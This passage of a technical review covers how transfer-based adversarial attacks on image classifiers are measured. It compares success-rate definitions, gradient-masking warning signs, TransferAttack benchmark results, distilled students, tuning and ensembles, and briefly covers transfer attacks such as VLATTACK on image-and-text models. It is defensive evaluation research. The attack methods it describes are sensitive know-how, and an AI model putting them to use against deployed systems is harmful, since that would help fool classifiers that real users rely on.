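Suppose the target model misclassifies 240 of 1,000 test images before the attack and 400 after it. Counting all images gives a success rate of 400/1,000, or 40%. If the first 240 stay wrong, the attack caused 160 new errors among the 760 initially correct images, a success rate of 21%. Accuracy falls by 16 points, from 76% to 60%. All three figures describe the same run, so a defender could make the system sound nearly twice as safe by reporting 21% instead of 40%.

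The two totals aren't enough to calculate this rate, because an attack sometimes pushes a misclassified image back to its correct label. If that happened to 20 of the original 240, the 400 errors would include 180 new ones, and the rate would be 180/760, or 24% rather than 21%. The tester therefore has to record the outcome for each image before and after the attack.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues count only images that every system compared classifies correctly before the attack. This makes comparisons fair, but it also makes each system's score depend on the others. Adding one inaccurate model removes the images it gets wrong, which are often the difficult ones, and may make all the other systems look more robust. Also reporting clean and robust accuracy on the full test set solves this problem.

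They also divide the transfer success rate by the target's white-box success rate. For the robust ResNet-50, this gives 7.0% / 32.2% = 0.22. The ratio helps compare targets of different robustness, as long as the white-box attack is a good one. If masked gradients weaken that attack, the ratio rises even if the transfer rate stays the same.

With several attacks, the tester should also report worst-case accuracy, which counts an image as correct only if the target withstands every attack on it:

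$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_a \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^a) = y_i\big] \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x_i^a) = y_i\big]$$

Here $x_i^a$ is the version of image $i$ made by attack $a$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose attack A is the one above, which causes 160 new errors, and attack B causes 150, 90 of them on the same images. Together they fool the target on 160 + 150 − 90 = 220 of the 760 images. Accuracy is 60% under A and 61% under B, but only 54% in the worst case. The two sides are equal only if one attack fools the target on every image that any other attack does.

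An attacker who has one try per image and can't know which attack will work can do no better on average than the best single attack, while one who can send every attacked version of the image achieves the worst-case figure. If the defence is random, the worst case also includes errors that happen by chance. A system that gets an image wrong 10% of the time, whatever the attacker does, will make at least one error in ten tries 65% of the time. Sending the clean image ten times shows how much of the drop in accuracy comes from chance.

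### Warning signs

A transfer attack that beats a white-box attack at the same perturbation limit suggests gradient masking, as in several of the cases above. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) relays three related signs: one-step attacks beat iterative ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, or an attack with no perturbation limit still fails on some images. Any of these means the white-box score is too high. The transfer score may still be sound, but only if it comes from surrogates whose gradients work.

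The tester should raise the attack's confidence until the success rate levels off, because some defences, such as defensive distillation, provide only a small margin of robustness that disappears at higher confidence. For attacks without a confidence setting, the tester should add steps until the surrogate's loss stops rising. The measure of confidence also matters, because *Transfer Attacks Revisited* tested real vision services and found that transfer increased with the gap between class probabilities, not with the gap between logits.

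A result from one surrogate is suspect even if the attack is strong, especially if the surrogate is an ordinary model and the target is defended. Relying on old attacks is a similar problem. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) dismissed much of the reported progress against white-box attacks as illusory, but counted the denoiser HGD as real progress against black-box ones. A year later, HGD gave essentially no protection against Sharma and colleagues' low-frequency examples.

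The last sign, a defence fitted to the test attacks, is harder to see from outside. It occurs when a builder picks the filter strength, rejection threshold or training checkpoint that scores best on those attacks. The final test needs surrogates and attack families that weren't used in tuning. Holding back some images isn't enough, because the same surrogate makes similar perturbations for new images. For example, a builder might tune against momentum attacks from convolutional networks and keep a transformer surrogate and the spectrum simulation method for the final test. An evaluator can fairly ask to see which attacks the builder had already used. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) provides a broader checklist of common errors.

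## What benchmark tests have found

Strong transfer attacks defeat most of the defences tested against them. In the broadest comparison, classifiers protected by one of two purifiers correctly labelled over 90% of the examples from a basic attack, but only 2% and 11% of those from a strong one. An adversarially trained model held up better. That comparison included no distilled student, so the evidence on adversarial distillation comes from smaller tests on CIFAR-10, most of which used weak attacks.

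### The TransferAttack benchmark

Wang and colleagues published TransferAttack, their benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, in February 2026. It uses 1,000 photographs compatible with ImageNet's classes. For most attacks, they crafted the examples on an ordinary ResNet-50 with a limit of 16/255 and sent them to seven other ordinary models and five defended ones. Three of the defended models purify the input, with the denoisers HGD and NRP and the diffusion-based DiffPure. The fourth has had adversarial training. The fifth uses randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of a picture and takes a vote. These are success rates for the attacker:

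| Attack | Adversarial training | HGD | Randomized smoothing | NRP | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 39.7% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 42.3% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 40.6% | 17.9% | 27.4% | 58.5% | 13.3% |
| Spectrum simulation | 46.0% | 72.9% | 36.5% | 75.3% | 35.0% |
| Ensemble of four surrogates | 43.4% | 63.0% | 31.4% | 93.8% | 20.6% |
| OPS | 60.9% | 98.1% | 69.4% | 92.5% | 88.9% |
| DRA | 70.8% | 93.2% | 85.7% | 86.4% | 75.3% |

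OPS, the strongest input-transformation attack, combines random transformations with random perturbations when it computes the gradient. DRA fine-tunes the surrogate model before attacking, so that the model's gradients better match the distribution of real images in each class.

Against I-FGSM, HGD ranks as the best defence and adversarial training as the second worst. Against OPS, a stronger attack, adversarial training ranks first and HGD last. A builder who tested only with I-FGSM would therefore have chosen the defence that performs worst against OPS. The attacker did not need to know about HGD, because the adversarial examples were made on a surrogate with no denoiser in front of it.

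The most effective attack varied by defence. DRA worked best against adversarial training and randomized smoothing, OPS against HGD and DiffPure, and an ensemble method called the Common Weakness Attack against NRP. Against the best attack on each defence, the adversarially trained model still labelled 29.2% of the pictures correctly, compared with 14.3% for randomized smoothing, 11.1% for DiffPure, 4.0% for NRP and 1.9% for HGD.

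### Errors that were there before the attack

These success rates count every misclassified picture, including those the target would have got wrong without an attack, so they depend partly on the target's clean error rate. Attacks seldom correct a model's mistakes, so its clean error rate can't be much higher than the lowest success rate any attack achieved against it.

For the adversarially trained model, the lowest rate was 38.4%, from an attack that trains a generator network to produce the perturbations. Several other weak attacks scored between 39.7% and 40.0%. Different attacks are unlikely to agree so closely unless most of the errors were already there, so the clean error is probably near 38%. On that assumption, OPS caused new errors on

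$$\frac{60.9 - 38.4}{100 - 38.4} = 36.5\%$$

of the pictures that the model had classified correctly. I-FGSM caused them on only about 2%.

The same calculation works for the other defences, using a low success rate for each as the ceiling on its clean error:

| Defence | Ceiling on clean error | OPS success on initially correct pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 38.4% | at least 37% |
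| Randomized smoothing | 26.2% | at least 59% |
| DiffPure | 8.7% | at least 88% |
| NRP | 15.3% | at least 91% |
| HGD | 1.4% | at least 98% |

(The last column gives minimums because the attack caused more of the errors if the clean error was lower.) The raw 60.9% therefore greatly understates how well adversarial training resisted OPS, but the adversarially trained model probably misclassified more than a third of the pictures even without an attack.

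The best choice among the five defences depends on the attack. Under spectrum simulation, DiffPure classified 65.0% of the pictures correctly, compared with 54.0% for the adversarially trained model, because DiffPure started from much higher clean accuracy. Under OPS, DiffPure classified only 11.1% correctly, compared with 39.1% for the adversarially trained model. Both differences are well beyond sampling error.

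### Coarse perturbations and extra surrogates

Blurring the gradient helps an attack get past DiffPure. The translation-invariant method (TIM) smooths each gradient with a Gaussian kernel before using it, which removes much of the gradient's fine detail. TIM and MI-FGSM both had a success rate of 57.9% against the ordinary VGG-16, and TIM did worse than MI-FGSM against the ordinary MobileNet-v2. But against DiffPure, TIM's success rate was 32.3%, compared with 13.3% for MI-FGSM. Another attack, which spreads excess gradient onto neighbouring pixels, reached 38.3% against DiffPure.

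This fits the earlier finding that low-frequency perturbations beat the NeurIPS 2017 defences. The random noise that DiffPure adds probably hides fine patterns better than coarse ones. But the benchmark doesn't report the spectrum of each perturbation, so this explanation needs a direct test.

The mixed-frequency attack, which replaces a picture's fine detail with detail from other pictures, also did relatively well against defences. Its average across all the models was slightly lower than spectrum simulation's (67.8% versus 68.7%), but it scored higher against DiffPure (46.5% versus 35.0%) and randomized smoothing (44.7% versus 36.5%). A tester who chose spectrum simulation for its higher average would have underestimated the risk to both defences.

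Adding VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 to the ResNet-50 surrogate raised the attack's success rate by 45 points against HGD and 35 against NRP, but by only 7 against DiffPure and 3 against adversarial training. HGD and NRP leave an ordinary classifier in place, so a perturbation that survives the denoiser and fools several ordinary classifiers is likely to fool that classifier too.

Spectrum simulation on the ResNet-50 alone beat the four-surrogate ensemble against every defence except NRP, so a better attack can help more than additional surrogates.

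### Attacks that need a particular wrong label

Targeted attacks avoid the clean-error problem because a model's ordinary mistakes rarely match the label the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues gave these attacks 300 steps instead of ten. All but one produced the chosen label at most 0.3% of the time on the adversarially trained model and at most 2.9% on DiffPure. HGD was again the exception among the defences. One attack that learns which transformations to combine succeeded against it 86.8% of the time.

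Wang and colleagues conclude that targeted attacks have limited effect on defences, which is true of every attack in their tables except OPS. OPS produced the chosen label on 45.2% of pictures against adversarial training, 36.3% against randomized smoothing and 39.1% against DiffPure. Strangely, it did worse against all seven ordinary models, with success rates from 13.0% to 34.3%. A result this unusual needs repeating before anyone relies on it, but it is reason enough to include OPS in a targeted test.

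### Transfer tests of distilled students

TransferAttack includes no distilled student model and no defence that combines the pixel and frequency domains. Its adversarially trained model is the closest substitute for a student, because both learn from adversarial examples. But a student also learns from a teacher's soft labels, which could change the errors it shares with an attacker's surrogate model.

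Papers on distillation include transfer tests, all on CIFAR-10 and with similar designs. *Revisiting Adversarial Robustness Distillation* tested RSLAD with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate. *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples* (2026) tested its method, CGARD, on a ResNet-18 student, with a WideResNet, a VGG-19 and a MobileNetV2 as surrogates. Li and colleagues tested CARD, the method that also retrains the teacher, with independently trained surrogates and a perturbation limit of 8/255. They tested each method with and without CARD on the same transferred images, so the two versions are directly comparable.

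The main weakness of these tests is the choice of attacks. All three papers used PGD and a variant that uses Carlini and Wagner's loss. PGD is close to I-FGSM, which did very badly in TransferAttack. Li and colleagues ran both attacks for 100 steps, which optimises them more thoroughly against the surrogate but doesn't necessarily make them transfer better. None of the three papers used OPS, spectrum simulation or momentum, so a good score is weak evidence of resistance to a determined attacker.

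A lead in white-box tests may also not carry over to transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 student trained with CGARD had 52.46% accuracy under AutoAttack, 0.44 points above the next best student in the comparison. The CGARD paper describes its transfer results only as "competitive".

In the study that put an autoencoder in front of an AdaAD student, a baseline student without the autoencoder was 66.94% and 72.82% accurate on AutoAttack examples from two adversarially trained surrogates. It was 4 to 5 points more accurate than a model trained adversarially without a teacher.

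This lead is the clearest sign that adversarial distillation helps against transfer attacks. The surrogates were also adversarially trained, which makes the test harder than one with ordinary surrogates. But part of the lead may come from higher clean accuracy, and nobody has shown that it holds against attacks crafted on the teacher or on another student of the same teacher.

Transferred examples also reduced accuracy less than direct ones. AutoAttack with the AdaAD student's own gradients reduced its accuracy to 51.15%, 16 to 22 points lower than in the two transfer tests. This is the expected order for a model that does not mask its gradients.

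### Query attacks on distilled students

Lee and Chung tested eight kinds of distilled student with three query attacks. RayS uses only the target's final label. Square Attack makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, while SPSA estimates the gradient from the target's outputs at nearby points. All the students were ResNet-18s taught by the Gowal teacher, one of the two that produced weak students in the earlier comparison. These are their accuracies on CIFAR-10:

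| Method | AutoAttack | RayS, 40,000 queries | Square, 5,000 queries | SPSA, 40,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 40.79% | 46.42% | 49.57% | 51.26% |
| IAD | 40.70% | 46.49% | 49.50% | 51.28% |
| AKD | 40.95% | 46.82% | 49.68% | 50.95% |
| RSLAD | 40.57% | 48.21% | 50.89% | 52.93% |
| AdaAD | 43.27% | 48.68% | 52.08% | 53.44% |
| IGDM with AdaAD | 44.76% | 49.67% | 52.01% | 53.83% |
| SAAD-C | 49.72% | 55.57% | 58.96% | 60.19% |
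| SAAD | 50.35% | 55.47% | 58.61% | 60.00% |

SAAD, which gives more weight to images the teacher is uncertain about, beat the older methods by about 6 points under every query attack. Parameter averaging, which the older methods lacked, probably inflated this lead, since it accounted for more than half of SAAD's lead over IGDM under AutoAttack. SAAD was also designed for difficult teachers like this one.

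The query results do show that none of these students depends heavily on hidden gradients. If one did, attacks that need no gradients would have beaten AutoAttack, but they were weaker for all eight. (Lee and Chung also tried six kinds of attack that the students had not trained on, some with larger perturbation limits. Average accuracy was 27.19% for SAAD and 18.25% for ARD, so even the best student loses much of its robustness outside the conditions it trained for.)

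These scores can't replace a transfer test, because a query attack can exploit any error the target makes near a picture, while a transfer attack succeeds only if the target shares an error with the surrogate. A target may make few errors near each picture but share most of them with a public model, such as its own teacher, or it may make many errors that no surrogate shares. The next study found that changing a single training setting can raise resistance to one attack while lowering it for the other.

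### Tuning a model against both attackers

In *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, Zimmer and Karame (2025) changed only ordinary training settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters. They trained ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 without adversarial examples and attacked them with perturbations limited to 8/255. They used the Common Weakness Attack on ten surrogates with standard settings for the transfer attack, and Square Attack with 500 queries for the query attack.

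| Learning rate | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard) | 95% | 0% | 26% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 1% | 22% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 31% | 20% |
| 0.0001 | 83% | 48% | 13% |

Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.0001 raised accuracy under transfer attacks by 48 points and halved accuracy under query attacks. The four models ranked in opposite orders under the two kinds of attack.

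Their explanation is that a low learning rate leaves the model in a sharper minimum of the training loss, which also makes its loss curve more steeply as the input changes. For query attacks, they use an earlier result that any perturbation $\delta$ able to raise the loss by $c$ must satisfy

$$\|\delta\| \ge \frac{c}{\|g\|} - 2\sigma \frac{c^2}{\|g\|^3}$$

where $g$ is the gradient with respect to the image and $\sigma$ is the largest curvature. With $c = 1$ and $\|g\| = 2$, the minimum is 0.375 when $\sigma = 0.5$ but only 0.25 when $\sigma = 1$. A more curved loss therefore guarantees less protection against an attacker who can search around the picture.

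The theory for transfer is less convincing. Zimmer and Karame state that more curvature in the target lowers an upper limit on the probability of transfer. The target's part of that limit is

$$\frac{\xi}{\ell - \epsilon B\left(1 + \sqrt{\frac{1+S}{2}}\right) - \sigma\epsilon^2}$$

where $\xi$ is the target's average loss, $\ell$ is its smallest loss on a wrong label, $B$ is the largest size of its gradient, and $S$ is the highest similarity between its gradients and the surrogate's. Raising $\sigma$ makes the denominator smaller, so by itself it raises the limit. The limit can fall only if the target's gradients also become different enough from the surrogate's. Their measurements do show gradient similarity changing with the learning rate, so this may well be the real cause, but the formula doesn't support the claim about curvature.

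They then searched 100 combinations of settings for a good compromise, for single models and for ensembles. The results below include a JPEG filter and a published adversarially trained model for comparison:

| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under transfer | Accuracy under queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned single model | 87% | 51% | 30% |
| Single model with JPEG filter | 85% | 35% | 30% |
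| Tuned ensemble of seven, same data | 90% | 47% | 46% |
| Tuned ensemble of five, separate data | 87% | 62% | 44% |
| Adversarial training | 86% | 69% | 68% |

Adversarial training defended best against both attacks, with almost the same clean accuracy as the tuned single model, so a builder with enough computing power for it has little reason to use tuning instead. The advantage of tuning is that it takes little computation. The recommended settings needed 41 passes over the data on average, compared with 186 for the standard ones, while adversarial training can take 40 hours on a graphics card.

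The transfer scores for the tuned models may also overstate their robustness. All ten surrogates were trained with standard settings, but an attacker who knew about the low learning rate could train surrogates the same way. Other attacks are also stronger than the Common Weakness Attack, which averaged 59.7% across all the models in TransferAttack, compared with 66.8% for the plain four-surrogate ensemble and 91.2% for OPS.

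For anyone building an ensemble, the most useful result is that training members on different data protects against transfer attacks better than varying only their random starting weights. Ensembles of three, five and seven models that differed only in their starting weights all had 0% accuracy under transfer at the standard learning rate. When each member instead trained on a separate part of the data, accuracy was 7% with three members, 45% with five and 63% with seven. Clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%, because each member saw fewer images. Members trained on the same data evidently make many of the same errors as each other and as the attacker's surrogates.

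### Training on examples from other models

Some defences address transfer attacks more directly. Ensemble adversarial training, which Florian Tramèr and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains the target model partly on adversarial examples crafted on other models whose weights stay fixed. PubDef, by Chawin Sitawarin and colleagues, uses a similar idea to defend against attackers who use publicly available models as surrogates.

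This should work best when the attacker's surrogates and methods resemble those used in training. Zimmer and Karame point out that adversarial training in general must not overfit to the kind of noise in its training examples. A fair test of either defence therefore needs surrogates and attacks not used in its training. OPS and DRA would be good choices, since both are much stronger than the attacks available when ensemble adversarial training appeared.

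A builder could combine this approach with distillation by training the student on some examples crafted on other models and labelled with the teacher's probabilities. The distillation methods described earlier craft their examples on the student, sometimes with the teacher's help, so their results don't show whether the combination would help.

### Nine older defences and an attacker with more data

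*Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood et al., 2020) is now mainly of historical interest because its defences and attacks are old, but it is still useful for showing how results change with the share of the training images that the attacker has. Against adversarial examples made with the momentum iterative method, an undefended CIFAR-10 network was 79.3% accurate when the attacker had 1% of the images and 25.9% accurate when the attacker had all of them.

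The table shows how many points each defence added to those two figures, and what it did to clean accuracy:

| Defence | Gain, attacker has 1% | Gain, attacker has 100% | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer Zones (eight models) | +20.0 | +66.7 | −17.1 |
| The Odds are Odd | +10.4 | +31.9 | −21.4 |
| Barrage of Random Transforms (four) | −6.0 | +18.4 | −17.7 |
| Feature distillation | −3.6 | +13.8 | −21.5 |
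| ComDefend | +10.9 | +8.4 | −4.3 |
| Distribution classifier | +0.7 | −1.0 | −9.6 |
| Error-correcting output codes | +14.0 | −3.0 | −3.7 |
| Ensemble diversity training | −6.2 | −11.2 | +1.5 |
| k-Winners-Take-All | −1.8 | −12.4 | −5.3 |

The top two defences can both reject a picture instead of labelling it. Buffer Zones puts a different secret transformation in front of each of its models and rejects the picture unless all the models give it the same label. The Odds are Odd adds noise to copies of the picture and rejects it if the logits change suspiciously. Mahmood and colleagues count a rejected adversarial example as a success for the defence, so a system that rejected every picture would score 100%. Under this rule, Buffer Zones scored 92.6% on adversarial examples, although it labelled only 75.7% of clean images correctly.

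Rejecting inputs helps by keeping labels from the attacker. But a user whose clean image is rejected gets no label either, so a builder needs to know how often that happens.

The ranking also changed with the dataset. On Fashion-MNIST, the gain from The Odds are Odd against the best-informed attacker fell from 31.9 points to 2.4, while the Barrage of Random Transforms gained 30.6 points with six transformations. Buffer Zones still ranked first, with a gain of 80.9 points. Feature distillation lowered clean accuracy by about one point in its designers' ImageNet test but by 21.5 points on CIFAR-10, and it made Fashion-MNIST results slightly worse under attack. A filter's settings need new tests on each dataset.

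Ensemble diversity training trains all members on the same images but encourages them to differ in their predictions for the wrong classes. It made the target easier to attack than a single undefended network at every level of attacker data. This result agrees with Zimmer and Karame's later finding that ensembles trained on the same data offered no protection from transfer attacks at standard settings.

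### Models that combine images and text

Transfer attacks also work on models that read both pictures and text, including models whose internals the attacker can't see. Wang and colleagues review attacks on several such tasks. Many of these models learn to represent a picture and its caption by similar lists of numbers, which gives an attacker a common target. The VLATTACK method searches for changes to the picture and the text together, and its examples transfer to models they weren't crafted on. Attacks that ignore the connection between picture and text often transfer less well.

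Their review covers these attacks but does not test them on the benchmark, so it does not show how well adversarial distillation or an input filter would protect against them. The results for image classifiers don't show this either, because a defence that protects only the image leaves the text open to attack, and a student model distilled to choose among ten labels has not learned to produce free text.

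The review also covers research on detectors that combine cameras with 3D sensors, which found that the weakest component limited the robustness of the whole system. A network that merges pixels with frequency coefficients could have the same problem, although nobody has tested one in this benchmark.

### Which results can be compared

The safest comparisons are between systems that received the same transferred examples in the same study. The AdaAD student's lead over adversarial training and the tests of CARD come close to this standard. In Zimmer and Karame's table, all the defences faced the same transfer attack at the same limit, but other researchers had trained the adversarially trained model, using a method that needed much more computation. The comparison is fair for a builder choosing between finished systems, but it does not isolate the effect of training on adversarial examples.

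Comparing scores across studies can be badly misleading. One adversarially trained model had 39.1% accuracy under OPS in TransferAttack, while another had 69% under the Common Weakness Attack in Zimmer and Karame's test. The first was tested on 1,000 classes with changes of up to 16/255, four times the limit that RobustBench uses for ImageNet. The second was tested on ten classes with a limit of 8/255 and a weaker attack. Two papers that both list "ResNet-50" as a surrogate may also have used quite different models, because recent public weights for the ResNet family come from stronger training and are more robust than the old ones.

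The AdaAD student's 66.94% and 72.82% are also not directly comparable with the 69% for adversarial training. All three are for CIFAR-10, but the first two come from AutoAttack on one adversarially trained surrogate at a time, and the third from a different attack on ten ordinary surrogates. The scoring may also differ. Zimmer and Karame describe their measure as accuracy, but their printed formula counts any picture whose label stays the same under attack, even if that label was already wrong.

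The most useful missing experiment would be small. It would test a distilled student, an adversarially trained model of the same architecture and a filtered version of each against OPS, DRA and spectrum simulation. The attacks would use ordinary models, adversarially trained models and the student's own teacher as surrogates. TransferAttack's code is public, so most of the work would be training the models.
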